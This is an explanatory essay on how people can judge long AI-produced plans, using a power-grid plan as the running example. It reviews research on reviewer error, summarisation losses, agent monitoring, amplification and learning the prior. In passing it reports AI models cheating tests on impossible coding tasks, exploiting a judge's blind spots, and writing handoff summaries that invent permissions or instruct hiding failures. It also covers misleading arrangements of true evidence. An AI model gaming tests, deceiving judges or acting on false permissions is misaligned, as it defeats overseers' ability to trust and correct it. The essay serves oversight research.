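Even when the text contains every relevant fact, a search through many plans can find a bad one that a judge approves by mistake. Suppose a judge approves only 5% of bad plans, far less than the 30% to 70% of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted in experiments. An AI system generates 100 bad plans, and the judge's mistakes on them are independent. The judge rejects all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so at least one passes with probability 99.4%. With 14 bad plans, a mistaken approval is more likely than not. To keep the risk at 1% over 100 plans, the judge could approve no more than about one bad plan in 10,000.

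This effect is called selection pressure, and it can occur without the judge reading 100 plans. In the vault example, the search uses a model of the judge, so it can discard thousands of candidates and show people only the winner. RLHF uses its reward model similarly. A utility that rejects a plan and asks for another is running the same search slowly, unless its rejections also teach the AI to plan better.

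How far to trust an approval also depends on what share of the candidates are good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate plans are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The judge approves 90 good plans and 495 bad ones, so about 85% of the approved plans are bad.

The 99.4% figure changes if the judge's mistakes are correlated. For example, the judge might have a blind spot on one occasion in ten that lets through half of all bad plans, and catch everything the rest of the time. The average error rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 bad plans passes falls to about 10%. When the blind spot is present, around 50 of them pass. If the blind spot is permanent, an AI trained on the judge's past verdicts can learn where it is and exploit it every time.

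Correlation between reviewers' errors does more harm. If two reviewers each miss 5% of bad plans independently, both miss only 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of 100 bad plans gets past both is 22%. With a third such reviewer, it falls to about 1%. But if each bad plan has a 3% chance of containing a fault that no engineer with the usual training would notice, the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is at least 95% (1 − 0.97^100), however many such engineers review them. Adding a reviewer with different training may therefore help more than adding several with the same background.

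### The errors that remain after review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to a plan that several AI developers favour, in which AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. It argues that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice, so the finished research could look better than human work while being less reliable.

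Some of the remaining errors may also be unlike any a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that writes a test for whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might never look for it. An experienced grid engineer knows where tired engineers make mistakes, such as in unit conversions or out-of-date drawings. That experience is less useful if an AI gets all of those right but assigns the same repair crew to two cities on one night.

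Separate pieces of evidence can also share a hidden weakness. In one of the paper's examples, an agent produces ten studies suggesting that the next model is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave. Similarly, the grid plan might come with ten reliability studies, each with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If every study used the same load forecast, and that forecast were the only likely source of error, the chance would be one in ten. A judge could check each study carefully and still be far too confident in the combined evidence.

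The paper makes an argument and does not measure how many errors survive review in AI research compared with human research. It does cite signs of the underlying tendency in current models. For instance, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

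### Is judging easier than producing?

These difficulties matter more if judging a plan is not generally much easier than producing one, as Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. His reasons are that a powerful system considers options that people never would, and that its plans work through a world that people only partly understand. Someone from the thirteenth century, for example, could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold. He argues that people could foresee all the effects of a system's actions only if it were much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

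Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that checking is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development, but gave little argument for this. Christiano also co-wrote the report on hidden thefts, but he explained that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, and that the real cases may well be easier.

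Leike argued more fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Many mathematical puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike also cites papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

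If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, the two would still agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. The committees can also agree and both be wrong, since reviewers with the same training can miss the same problems. More seriously, Leike acknowledges that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to check. If reviewers cannot safely run code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

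John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses everyday experience to argue the opposite in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that careful research into almost any object at home, such as a refrigerator or a desk chair, would reveal faults worth paying to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults because buyers don't know what to look for. People who delegate research to AI would be in the same position. The discussion under the post includes the example of a product that works only if 100 workers each do their part correctly. When it fails, even the worker who made one connector cannot tell whether that connector caused the failure.

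Commenters objected that popular products often turn out to have clever features that buyers never noticed. One also suggested that the two sides were discussing different claims. Christiano claims that checking something takes less work than making something equally complex, while Wentworth's examples show that checking is often unreliable in absolute terms. Another commenter explained that both can be true because people who make something can stick to methods they understand, while people who check it have to deal with whatever the maker did.

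Christiano and Leike's argument holds for part of the grid plan. Finding a switching schedule that keeps every line within its limits may take a long search, but an engineer with standard software can quickly check a finished schedule against those limits. Their argument doesn't show that the judge has time to check the whole plan, however. If the plan would have taken engineers 100,000 hours to write, and reviewing it takes the same fraction of that effort as at NeurIPS, the review would take 1,200 hours, but the judge has only 40.

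Wentworth's point applies to questions the judge never thinks to ask. The plan includes a forecast that the hospital will lose power for nine hours a year. The judge accepts the figure without asking whether those hours would come as nine separate one-hour failures, which would be a nuisance, or as a single nine-hour failure, which could outlast the generator's fuel. In the second case, approving the plan could be a mistake even if the forecast is accurate and the judge understands every word of it.

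Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where the plan depends on something no engineer knows. Suppose the settings for new solar equipment and for older safety relays are each sensible alone, but together cause a surge that nobody has modelled. A judge could read both settings side by side and find nothing wrong. Engineers often approve equipment they cannot fully analyse, but they test it first and correct what fails. Bowkis and colleagues consider such correction the main reason science progresses despite poor individual judgement, but they argue that it cannot be safely relied on when the first failure could be a catastrophe. The utility could rebuild one district and watch for surges before approving the next, but it could not test whether the finished grid would restart after a nationwide blackout without causing one.

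## Judging a summary instead of the full description

A judge who cannot read all of the grid plan can read a summary of it. The plan may be too long for a language model to summarise in one pass, so the usual method is recursive summarisation, which has four steps:

1. Cut the text into chunks short enough to summarise directly.
2. Summarise each chunk.
3. Join neighbouring summaries, about ten at a time, and summarise each group.
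4. Repeat until a single summary covers the whole text.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to summarise novels with GPT-3, which could process only about 1,500 words at a time. They split an average book into about 200 chunks of about 450 words, and most books needed four rounds of summarising. Each summary was usually five to ten times shorter than its input. The model also received earlier summaries from the same round as context for the story so far.

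Paid reviewers trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which after the first round was itself a set of summaries. This spared them from reading whole books, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. But if a first-round summary contained a mistake, a second-round reviewer could not see it and might reward the model for repeating it accurately. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting reviewers consult the original text, but left it for later because the model's context was short and reviewers would have had more work.

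To test the finished summaries, they chose 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of the human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries from any single step, because each step added errors to those from earlier steps. The model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with the 2008 election victory. The best human summary also covers Obama's upbringing and marriage.

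### What survives five rounds

Suppose a model applies the same method to the grid plan, with 5,000 chunks of 2,000 words each and 200-word summaries. Merging ten summaries at a time reduces the 5,000 chunk summaries to 500, then 50, then 5, then 1. A decisive detail therefore has to survive five rounds of summarizing, one for the chunks and four for the merges. If it survives each round with probability *s*, independently of the others, it reaches the final summary with probability *s*^5.

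| What the judge reads | Words | Reading time | Survival at 90% a round | Survival at 99% a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 summaries, after one round | 1,000,000 | 69 hours | 90% | 99% |
| 500 summaries, after two rounds | 100,000 | 7 hours | 81% | 98% |
| 50 summaries, after three rounds | 10,000 | 42 minutes | 73% | 97% |
| 5 summaries, after four rounds | 1,000 | 4 minutes | 66% | 96% |
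| 1 summary, after five rounds | 200 | 50 seconds | 59% | 95% |

A judge with 40 hours has no reason to read only the final 200 words. Reading all 500 second-round summaries takes 7 hours and raises the chance of seeing the detail from 59% to 81%. The judge can spend the other 33 hours checking those summaries against the plan.

The calculation's 90% survival rate is plausible only for details that the model identifies as important. A 200-word summary has room for only about a tenth of a 2,000-word chunk, so most details must be lost in the first round.

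The independence assumption also hides differences between details. Suppose half of the decisive details always survive, while the other half survive each round 80% of the time. On average, 90% still survive the first round and 66% reach the final summary, which is better than 59%. But a detail from the vulnerable half reaches the final summary only 33% of the time. Whatever made it look minor in the first round is likely to make it look minor in the next.

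The decisive faults in a description may well be in details that a summary is likely to leave out. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists the kinds of detail that summaries tend to lose and later questions often depend on, including exact values, units, negations and rejected options. In the grid plan, one missing "not" could reverse a safety instruction.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, explain the underlying problem with information theory. A summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which question will matter. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question *Q*, *H*(*Y*|*Q*) the uncertainty about that answer in bits, *B* the number of bits the summary retains, and |𝒴| the number of possible answers. When *B* is less than the question requires, the probability of error is at least

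(*H*(*Y*|*Q*) − *B* − 1) / log₂|𝒴|.

Suppose the judge asks which of 1,000 power lines will be in service in January, and each line is equally likely to be in or out of service. A complete answer contains 1,000 bits. If the summary retains 400 bits about the lines, any answer based on it has at least a 59.9% chance of getting one or more lines wrong. Real outages follow patterns, so a real summary could do better. A summariser that knew the question in advance could also devote all its space to the lines.

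Measurements suggest that models keep themes much better than details. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divided 16 recent novels, averaging 101,000 tokens, into short passages. GPT-4o listed each passage's main themes, supporting ideas and fine details. Six models then received the whole book and wrote a summary to answer a question about one passage.

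| Facts from the passage | Share included, questions about meaning | Share included, questions about plot |
|---|---|---|
| Main themes | 76% to 90% | 77% to 95% |
| Supporting ideas | 43% to 54% | 43% to 64% |
| Fine details | 11% to 27% | 15% to 38% |

The models omitted more details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end, and longer summaries did not include noticeably more of the facts. A good summary should leave out most details, so these figures are not failure rates. The models also date from 2024, and a 2,000-word chunk is easier to summarise than a novel. Even so, the 90% in the grid calculation is far more realistic for themes than for the setting of one relay.

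### Details that matter only together

A detail is hardest to preserve when it matters only in combination with one from another chunk. In the January fault described earlier, the maintenance schedule includes an outage that looks routine, and the load forecast is based on the routine assumption that the line will be available. Nothing in either document marks its detail as important, so a model summarising one without the other could easily leave it out.

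If the two passages are in random chunks, they have an 80% chance of first coming together in the final merge. By then, each has been through four rounds separately. If each passage has a 90% chance of surviving a round, both reach the final merge only 43% of the time (0.9^8). If each looks routine and has a 50% chance per round, both reach it 0.4% of the time. The model must then also detect the conflict and have room to mention it.

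*IterSynth* (2026) describes a similar failure in an AI search agent that keeps a running summary of its findings. In some attempts, the agent found everything it needed but answered wrongly after its summary recorded two facts correctly and left out the relationship between them. The evidence comes from inspecting a small model's failed attempts, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

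Wu and colleagues had already seen their model make a mistake because it lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The researchers also worried about mysteries, where an early detail becomes important only later, and about resentment that builds through hints too small to mention in any chapter summary.

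One remedy is to collect the relevant details before summarising. For the grid plan, a model could list every planned outage and every line that a forecast relies on, and ordinary software could compare the two lists. *IterSynth* similarly suggests summaries that record relationships explicitly. The comparison would catch the January fault, but only because someone thought to compare outages with forecasts. It would not catch the surge between solar equipment and safety relays if nobody knew that those settings interact.

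### False statements, omissions and misleading arrangements

A summary can mislead its reader by stating something false, by leaving out something important, or by arranging true statements so that they suggest a false conclusion. False statements are the easiest to check, because the judge knows from each statement what to look for. If every claim links to the chunk it came from, the judge can check one with about eight minutes of reading, or 15 in about two hours.

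Linking a summary sentence to the right source passage matters a great deal for checking its accuracy. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the right passage, its verdicts matched experts' 91.6% of the time. A similar GPT-4o checker that used the whole book matched them 52.9% of the time, close to guessing. Paid online workers with the right passage matched them 67.8% of the time.

Newer models do better with long texts but still make many mistakes. *LongNovel* (2026) tested AI checkers on summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters. Half of the summaries contained false statements. With texts of 100,000 tokens, the best model classified 83% of the summaries correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 67% correctly, down from 75.5% at 16,000 tokens. Letting three models vote was no better than using the best one alone. The 100,000-token test had only 100 summaries, so the best model's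 true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%.

A judge can also check the end of a summary first. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that the last part was the least accurate for nearly all the models it tested, and increasingly so as summaries grew longer. Errors may also grow as models merge summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, reduced this problem by giving the model relevant source passages again at each merge. This consistently beat merging the summaries alone in tests on legal texts and stories.

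A judge can't catch some false statements by checking a single passage. If the summary says that no line the forecast relies on is out of service in January, the judge could confirm this only by finding every outage. Checking a claim like this about the whole plan is as hard as checking for an omission.

When a summary omits something, the judge has no sentence to check. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs human evaluators to assess accuracy by verifying each claim against the source, and completeness by deciding whether the summary captures the key information. Judging completeness requires knowing what the source contains, which for the grid plan means reading all of it. Comparing a random sample of chunks with their summaries could reveal that the summaries often omit important things, but it is a poor way to find one particular omission.

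AI systems also have trouble noticing omissions. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), an AI system answered 1,540 questions about long conversations from summaries alone and got 378 (24.5%) wrong. The needed information was missing from the summary in 41.3% of these failures. In others, the summary had replaced a specific fact with a vague one, such as "her home country" instead of "Sweden". A separate component determined whether to use the summary or return to the full record. It used the summary for 106 of the 378 failed questions, and in 96 of those cases the summary did not contain the answer.

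*ReadingMachine* (2026) checks for omissions more directly. It first extracts individual points from a collection of texts, then looks for points that the summary left out and puts them back. The number of points flagged as missing stayed high in every pass and even rose, partly because the system rewrites its summaries from scratch each time and deliberately flags too many. Still, the judge gets a list of possible omissions, which an ordinary summary doesn't provide. The list depends on the quality of the first extraction, and for a 10-million-word plan it could be too long to read.

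A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose it says that the rural hospital gets a new supply cable in March, and that its meter records no interruptions from March onwards. A reader would naturally conclude that the cable ended the power cuts. But the plan also moves the meter behind the hospital's generator in March, which would hide any interruptions. The judge could check both statements against the plan and find them both true.

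Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this kind of deception on AI readers. Their system selected and arranged truthful posts about six news events to suggest 1,090 rumours that no single post established. For example, some posts said a police officer was present at the start of an attack, and later posts reported the officer's death. The AI readers concluded that the officer was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the suggested rumours in more than 65% of runs. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five readers voted, or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the posts.

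These rates do not show how often an ordinary summary would mislead a person, because they come from a system built to mislead and its readers were all AI models. The arrangement also took some effort. For one event, a single prompt achieved 27% acceptance, compared with 77% for the full system, which drafted, ordered and revised the posts. But an AI trained to produce summaries that judges approve could learn to make such arrangements without being asked.

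Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the suggested conclusion. Telling the readers the result raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The grid judge could do something similar by writing down each conclusion drawn from the summary and asking for a passage that states it. This check would cast doubt on the conclusion that the cable ended the power cuts, which no passage states. It would also wrongly cast doubt on some sound conclusions, including the discovery that the maintenance schedule conflicts with the load forecast, because no single passage states that either.

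### Summaries of what an agent did

People who delegate work to AI agents also choose between reading a long record of the work and a short account of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that used a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. The agent's record lists every step, with screenshots and summaries of groups of steps.

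In the first study, participants found this record tiring to review and missed small errors with large effects. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the plan was sensible without showing which step went wrong.

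In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. The new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Original record | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when participants correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
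| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful effect on accuracy. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for higher confidence is only slightly stronger. Even so, saving 41 seconds does not justify a display that makes people more confident in their wrong approvals. One likely cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants could also search the web and redo the tasks themselves, which the grid judge cannot do, and this may have reduced the difference in accuracy.

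Another approach is to have an AI monitor pick out the decisions that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for such monitors from software projects and real coding sessions. It has three parts:

- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted conditions from a project's specification, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the specification no longer covered.
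- **Silent changes.** They made five changes to each project that contradicted its specification but passed all the existing tests, such as scoring answers by similar meaning when the specification required an exact match.
- **Decisions users objected to.** The monitor read a real session up to the point where the user complained, and had to identify the decision behind the complaint.

Eight models took the test, first with the original material and then with a version that groups related evidence and links it to its source. Software builds this version by fixed rules, without a language model rewriting anything. The grouped version improved the main score for seven of the eight models on missing requirements and on decisions users objected to. On silent changes, no model's scores fell. But the best score for identifying the decisions users objected to rose only from 0.51 to 0.52 out of 1,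 so even the best model missed much of what users cared about.

The real sessions are also limited to decisions that a user eventually noticed and disliked. They leave out faults that no user noticed, which matter because a fault in the grid plan could go unnoticed until the January outage.

### Summaries that agents write for themselves

An agent working on something as long as the grid plan would probably fill its context window many times. When the window fills, agents commonly summarise their work so far, drop most of the history and continue from the summary. Often no person reads these handoff summaries, although all of the agent's later work depends on them.

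Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for handoff summaries that changed what the agent was allowed to do. Two small open models carried out invented office and coding tasks, each with an exact record of permissions. The agent that continued the work saw only the summary and its general instructions. In about 2,100 summaries of new tasks, two AI readers confirmed these rates:

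| Unsupported statement in the summary | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction that did not exist | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| A permission the agent did not have | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The true rates could be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple rule-based program had flagged. The tasks also included tempting forbidden actions, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary work or larger models. Chu also cites OpenAI's checks of summaries written during training, which flagged instructions telling the agent to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

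False permissions were rarer than false restrictions but more dangerous. In one task, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Across two sets of tests, agents that received a false permission acted without authorisation in 24 of 120 runs. This fell to 7 when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, and to zero when agents had the full history. In a later test, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, and could be due to chance. Removing false restrictions had no reliable effect on new tasks.

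Low rates can still add up over a long project. If each handoff had a 1.3% chance of introducing a false permission, independently of the others, an agent that summarised its work 50 times would have a 48% chance of introducing at least one. In the grid plan, the false permission might be one to disconnect the hospital, which an engineer had given but since withdrawn.

A small change to the agents' instructions prevented most of the false restrictions. The original instructions stated only that some actions need approval. Chu replaced this with a sentence limiting approval to cases where the rules or the user's request require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The number of unauthorised actions did not change significantly.

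## Looking up small parts of a description that is never written out

A judge can start with a question and look up only the parts of the description that bear on it, instead of relying on a summary. To find out whether the rural hospital will have power in January, the judge needs to know which lines supply it, which of them are out of service that month, and how much the others can carry. Each answer might be one paragraph of the grid plan. These lookups would also expose the conflict between the maintenance schedule and the load forecast, if somebody asks about that line. The method also works for an implicit description, because a model can write each paragraph when the judge asks for it.

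### Amplification

Amplification uses this kind of question-splitting to train a model. Christiano and colleagues pair a person with several copies of the model in training. The person takes a hard question, puts easier ones to the copies and combines their answers. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers sample questions with the copies' help, and software records every subquestion and every final answer.
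2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give the combined answers directly, in one step.

The first model starts by answering at random, so at first it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone. Once it has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns too. If this works, its answers come to resemble those of an enormous team of people who each handle a small piece of the question.

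No one on this team has to read all of a long document. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking about the largest risks in a hundred-page design. A person may be able to split that question without reading the design, and keep splitting until each piece depends on a single fact. To compare two designs for a public transit system, a person could ask about usefulness, cost and risk, then split the question about usefulness into questions about particular groups of passengers, capacity, and how often the service will be down. The splitting can be inefficient, because the model can learn from the team as long as the team does a little better than one copy alone.

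The 2018 experiments tested the training process on five artificial tasks, with a short program doing the splitting instead of a person. In one task, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find where an item would end up after, say, 12 shuffles. The program split this into finding where the item would be after six shuffles, then where an item starting from there would be after six more. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, which needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

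A model can therefore progress from easy questions to hard ones without anyone supplying the hard answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments do not show whether people can split real problems. The experiments were also easier than real problems because the program always got the correct answer when it looked up a basic fact, such as whether two points in a network were connected. But if the grid judge asks whether a line is in service, the answer comes from the AI whose plan is under review.

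Mistakes can also build up from level to level. If a model gets 99% of the simplest questions right, and each harder question needs two independent correct answers from the level below, accuracy falls to 98% at the next level and 72% after five levels. Accuracy dropped only slightly at each level in the experiments, but the facts there were certain and the splits were exact.

The finished model doesn't keep the tree of subquestions either. It answers in one step and may use methods quite different from the question-splitting it learned from, so the judge may get an answer with no reliable record of the reasoning behind it.

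### Knowledge that comes from data

An AI system learns some things from patterns in data and has no argument for them. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021). Two AI advisers disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by considering energy or forces, and each can only point to what worked on earlier problems. Splitting the question into parts doesn't settle the disagreement unless someone reviews all those problems. The grid plan's load forecast might similarly rest on twenty years of hourly readings from 5,000 substations, or 876 million numbers.

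*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed going through the data once and writing down what can be learned from it. Let *D* be a set of past questions *x* with known answers *y*, and let *D\** be the new questions. Developers would normally fit a neural network to *D* and apply it to *D\**. But many rules can fit *D* equally well, and which one the network learns depends on details of its design and training. Christiano wanted this to depend instead on a person's prior, which is the probability the person gives each hypothesis before seeing the data.

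He built up the method from easier cases. With little data and few new questions, a person could study the data and answer the questions alone. With many new questions, the person could answer a random sample, and a model could learn to predict their answers to the rest. When there is too much data to study, the person would instead receive *Z*, a few pages of background text containing forecasting rules, assumptions and estimates. *Z* can express uncertainty, for example by putting a quantity between 2 and 3. A search then looks for the *Z* that maximises

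log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y*|*x*, *Z*),

where the sum runs over every question and answer in *D*. Prior(*Z*) is the probability a person would give the background text before seeing the data. The model *f*(*y*|*x*, *Z*) predicts how probable a person would consider answer *y* to question *x* if they took *Z* as given. The first term favors text that people find believable, and the second favors text that would have helped them predict the past.

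The formula follows from Bayes' rule, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains. If the cases are independent given *Z*, the probability of *Z* given the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probabilities it gives to all the known answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best *Z* is therefore the text a person would find most probable if they could study all of *D*, although they only consider one case at a time.

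A commenter asked what would stop *f* from learning facts about the data on its own, which would make *Z* unnecessary. Christiano answered that *f* is trained only to match what a person would predict after taking *Z* as given. A fact about the data improves the score only if it is in *Z*, where people can examine it.

Once the search has found a good *Z*, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions. Another model then learns to answer the rest as people would.

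### Huskies on snow

Barnes uses photographs of dogs to explain the purpose of the method, which she calls imitative generalisation. The people labelling them know what dogs look like but not how to tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A network might learn that snow means husky and get the new photographs wrong.

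In this case, *Z* is an instruction book for the labellers. One version describes a husky as a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and another as any dog in a picture with a lot of snow. Both give the right labels for the old photographs. But even people who have never heard of huskies know that breeds differ in their bodies, not in the backgrounds of their photographs, so they give the first version a higher prior.

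Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs, and people using either version give each correct label a probability of 90%. The second term of the formula is then 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5, for both versions. If people give the wolf version a prior of 1 in 10 and the snow version a prior of 1 in 10,000, the totals are −12.8 and −19.7, so the wolf version has the higher total. If people using the snow version instead gave each correct label a probability of 98%, its total would rise to −11.2, which is higher than the wolf version's.

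A person's prior therefore matters most when two texts fit the data about equally well, as with the hospital meter that sits behind a generator. One text states that the hospital never loses power. Another states that it loses power for nine hours a year and that the meter cannot record this. Both predict the same readings, so people will choose the text they find more believable, which could easily be the wrong one.

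Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that even with the right *Z*, the final model could fail on rare occasions. A model might learn from 1,000 human answers and then answer 10,000 more questions, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a disastrous answer to each. It would get through training without a disaster 90% of the time, and would then give at least one disastrous answer in use 63% of the time. Christiano agreed that the method only controls average quality, and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

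### From a few pages to a trillion words

A few pages of background cannot contain everything a network learns from billions of examples. Christiano noted that people relying on those pages would do worse than someone who had spent years practising on the data. He therefore allowed *Z* to be too long for anyone to read in full. With amplification, assistants would find the passages relevant to a question, and in a debate the two sides could quote them.

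A commenter asked why assistants who can search an enormous *Z* shouldn't just search the data. Christiano answered that the assistants would still have to learn as much from the data as a network does. The commenter also suggested that a *Z* smaller than the data would save work, because the data would need to be studied only once, during the search for *Z*.

The library might still need to be trillions of words long. Christiano suggested training a model to return the *i*-th word when given the number *i*, so that the library is never written out. But he doubted that this would work with one continuous text and preferred a tree, an approach he calls approval-maximizing representations. The top of the tree is a compact object that nobody can read. The model unpacks it into slightly simpler objects, then unpacks those in turn, until it reaches passages that a person can read. It only has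 to unpack one object at a time.

In an earlier version of the idea, the simplest pieces are snippets of text that take about five seconds to understand. A model compresses a message of up to 1,000 snippets into one symbol of a richer language, then unpacks it. A person with AI help judges whether the unpacked message is a good copy of the original. A symbol at the next level unpacks into up to 1,000 of these symbols, or up to a million snippets in total.

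Christiano accepted that this compression would lose some information and hoped it would keep the most important details. But if the model drops a detail while building the tree, nobody can look it up afterwards, so the tree can fail in the same way as a summary.

The tree's main advantage is that a reader can reach any page quickly. A trillion words fill 2 billion pages of 500 words. If each object unpacks into ten others, ten steps are enough to reach any page, because ten steps can distinguish 10 billion pages. A reader who reads 500 words at each step reads 5,000 words in total, about 5 billionths of the text, in about 21 minutes. The grid judge could make 115 such searches in 40 hours. In the 10-million-word plan, which fills 20,000 pages, a search takes five steps, so the judge could make 230 in the same time.

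The reader still has to choose the right branch at each step. If the labels lead to the right choice 90% of the time, a ten-step search reaches the right page 35% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Readers can go back and try another branch, but only if they realise they are on the wrong page. If nobody suspects a fault, readers may have no question that would start a search for it.

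A false or harmful claim could also go unread until it affects a decision. Christiano answered that the model assessing Prior(*Z*) can look up any word and has an incentive to look for parts that make *Z* needlessly complicated. Every word that matters later should therefore count towards the assessment, at least indirectly. This depends on assistants recognising what is wrong with a passage they find, which is harder when the problem involves several passages.

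### When believable parts make an unbelievable whole

Using *Z* to answer a question is easier than deciding whether to believe it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that someone labelling a photograph of a dog may need only the descriptions of similar dogs. But to estimate Prior(*Z*), they have to assess everything in *Z* together.

The probabilities of single claims don't determine the probability that the whole description is true. If 1,000 claims are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the claims are either all true or all false, that chance is 99%. A person could assign every claim the correct probability and still not know which figure is closer to the truth.

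One critic of the scheme objected that they did not know, even in theory, how to assign a prior to many large claims together. It can't be built up from the parts, because the parts can interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Barnes replied that people would have AI help and would only need to judge whether a change made *Z* more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how serious the remaining difficulty was.

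Comparisons avoid the problem that a trillion-word text almost certainly contains a mistake somewhere, which makes the probability that every word is true close to zero for any *Z*, however useful. But the effect of a change can depend on distant parts of the text. Moving a line's maintenance from October to January looks harmless to someone who hasn't seen the forecast that relies on it. Barnes's reply therefore makes the judgement smaller, but the judge still needs to know what else the change affects.

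AI assistants could look for conflicts by checking pages in pairs. The grid plan's 20,000 pages make about 200 million pairs, which is too many for a person to check but perhaps not for software. These checks could find the January fault. But a plan can pass every pairwise check and still be impossible to carry out. If the utility has two repair crews and the plan schedules jobs in three cities on the same night, any two of the jobs can go ahead but all three cannot. Checking every group of three pages would take about 1.3 trillion comparisons, and some faults would involve four pages or more.

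*Notes on Learning the Prior* proves the general point with a four-sided die. Each row below contains three claims about a single roll.

| Three claims about the roll | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
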